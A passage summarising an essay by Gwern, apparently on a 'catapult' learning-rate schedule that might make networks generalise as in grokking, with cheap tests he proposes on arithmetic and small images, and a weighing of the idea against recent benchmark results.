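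An effect called grokking makes the idea less far-fetched. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic until it had memorised every example but still failed on new problems. After much more training, it sometimes solved the new problems too, because it had replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Nobody knows whether a large language model would do the same, and waiting for that to happen with ordinary training would cost far too much.

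Gwern suggests tests that need little compute, using arithmetic and small images. He would check whether catapulted networks improve faster with size on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, even if they do worse on average. For images, he would check whether a small catapulted network resists adversarial examples. He considers this an especially good test because most other theories give no reason to expect an unusual learning-rate schedule to help.

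Gwern's proposal concerns a different kind of scaling from the one that produced today's models, so their success doesn't refute it. But the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the case that fixing inhuman-looking failures requires a wholly new training method, and the essay's examples of brittle arithmetic come from models of GPT-4's generation. The lower scores on repeated easy questions are more compatible with his diagnosis. Gwern labels the proposal "unlikely" but gives it his highest rating for importance if it is right.
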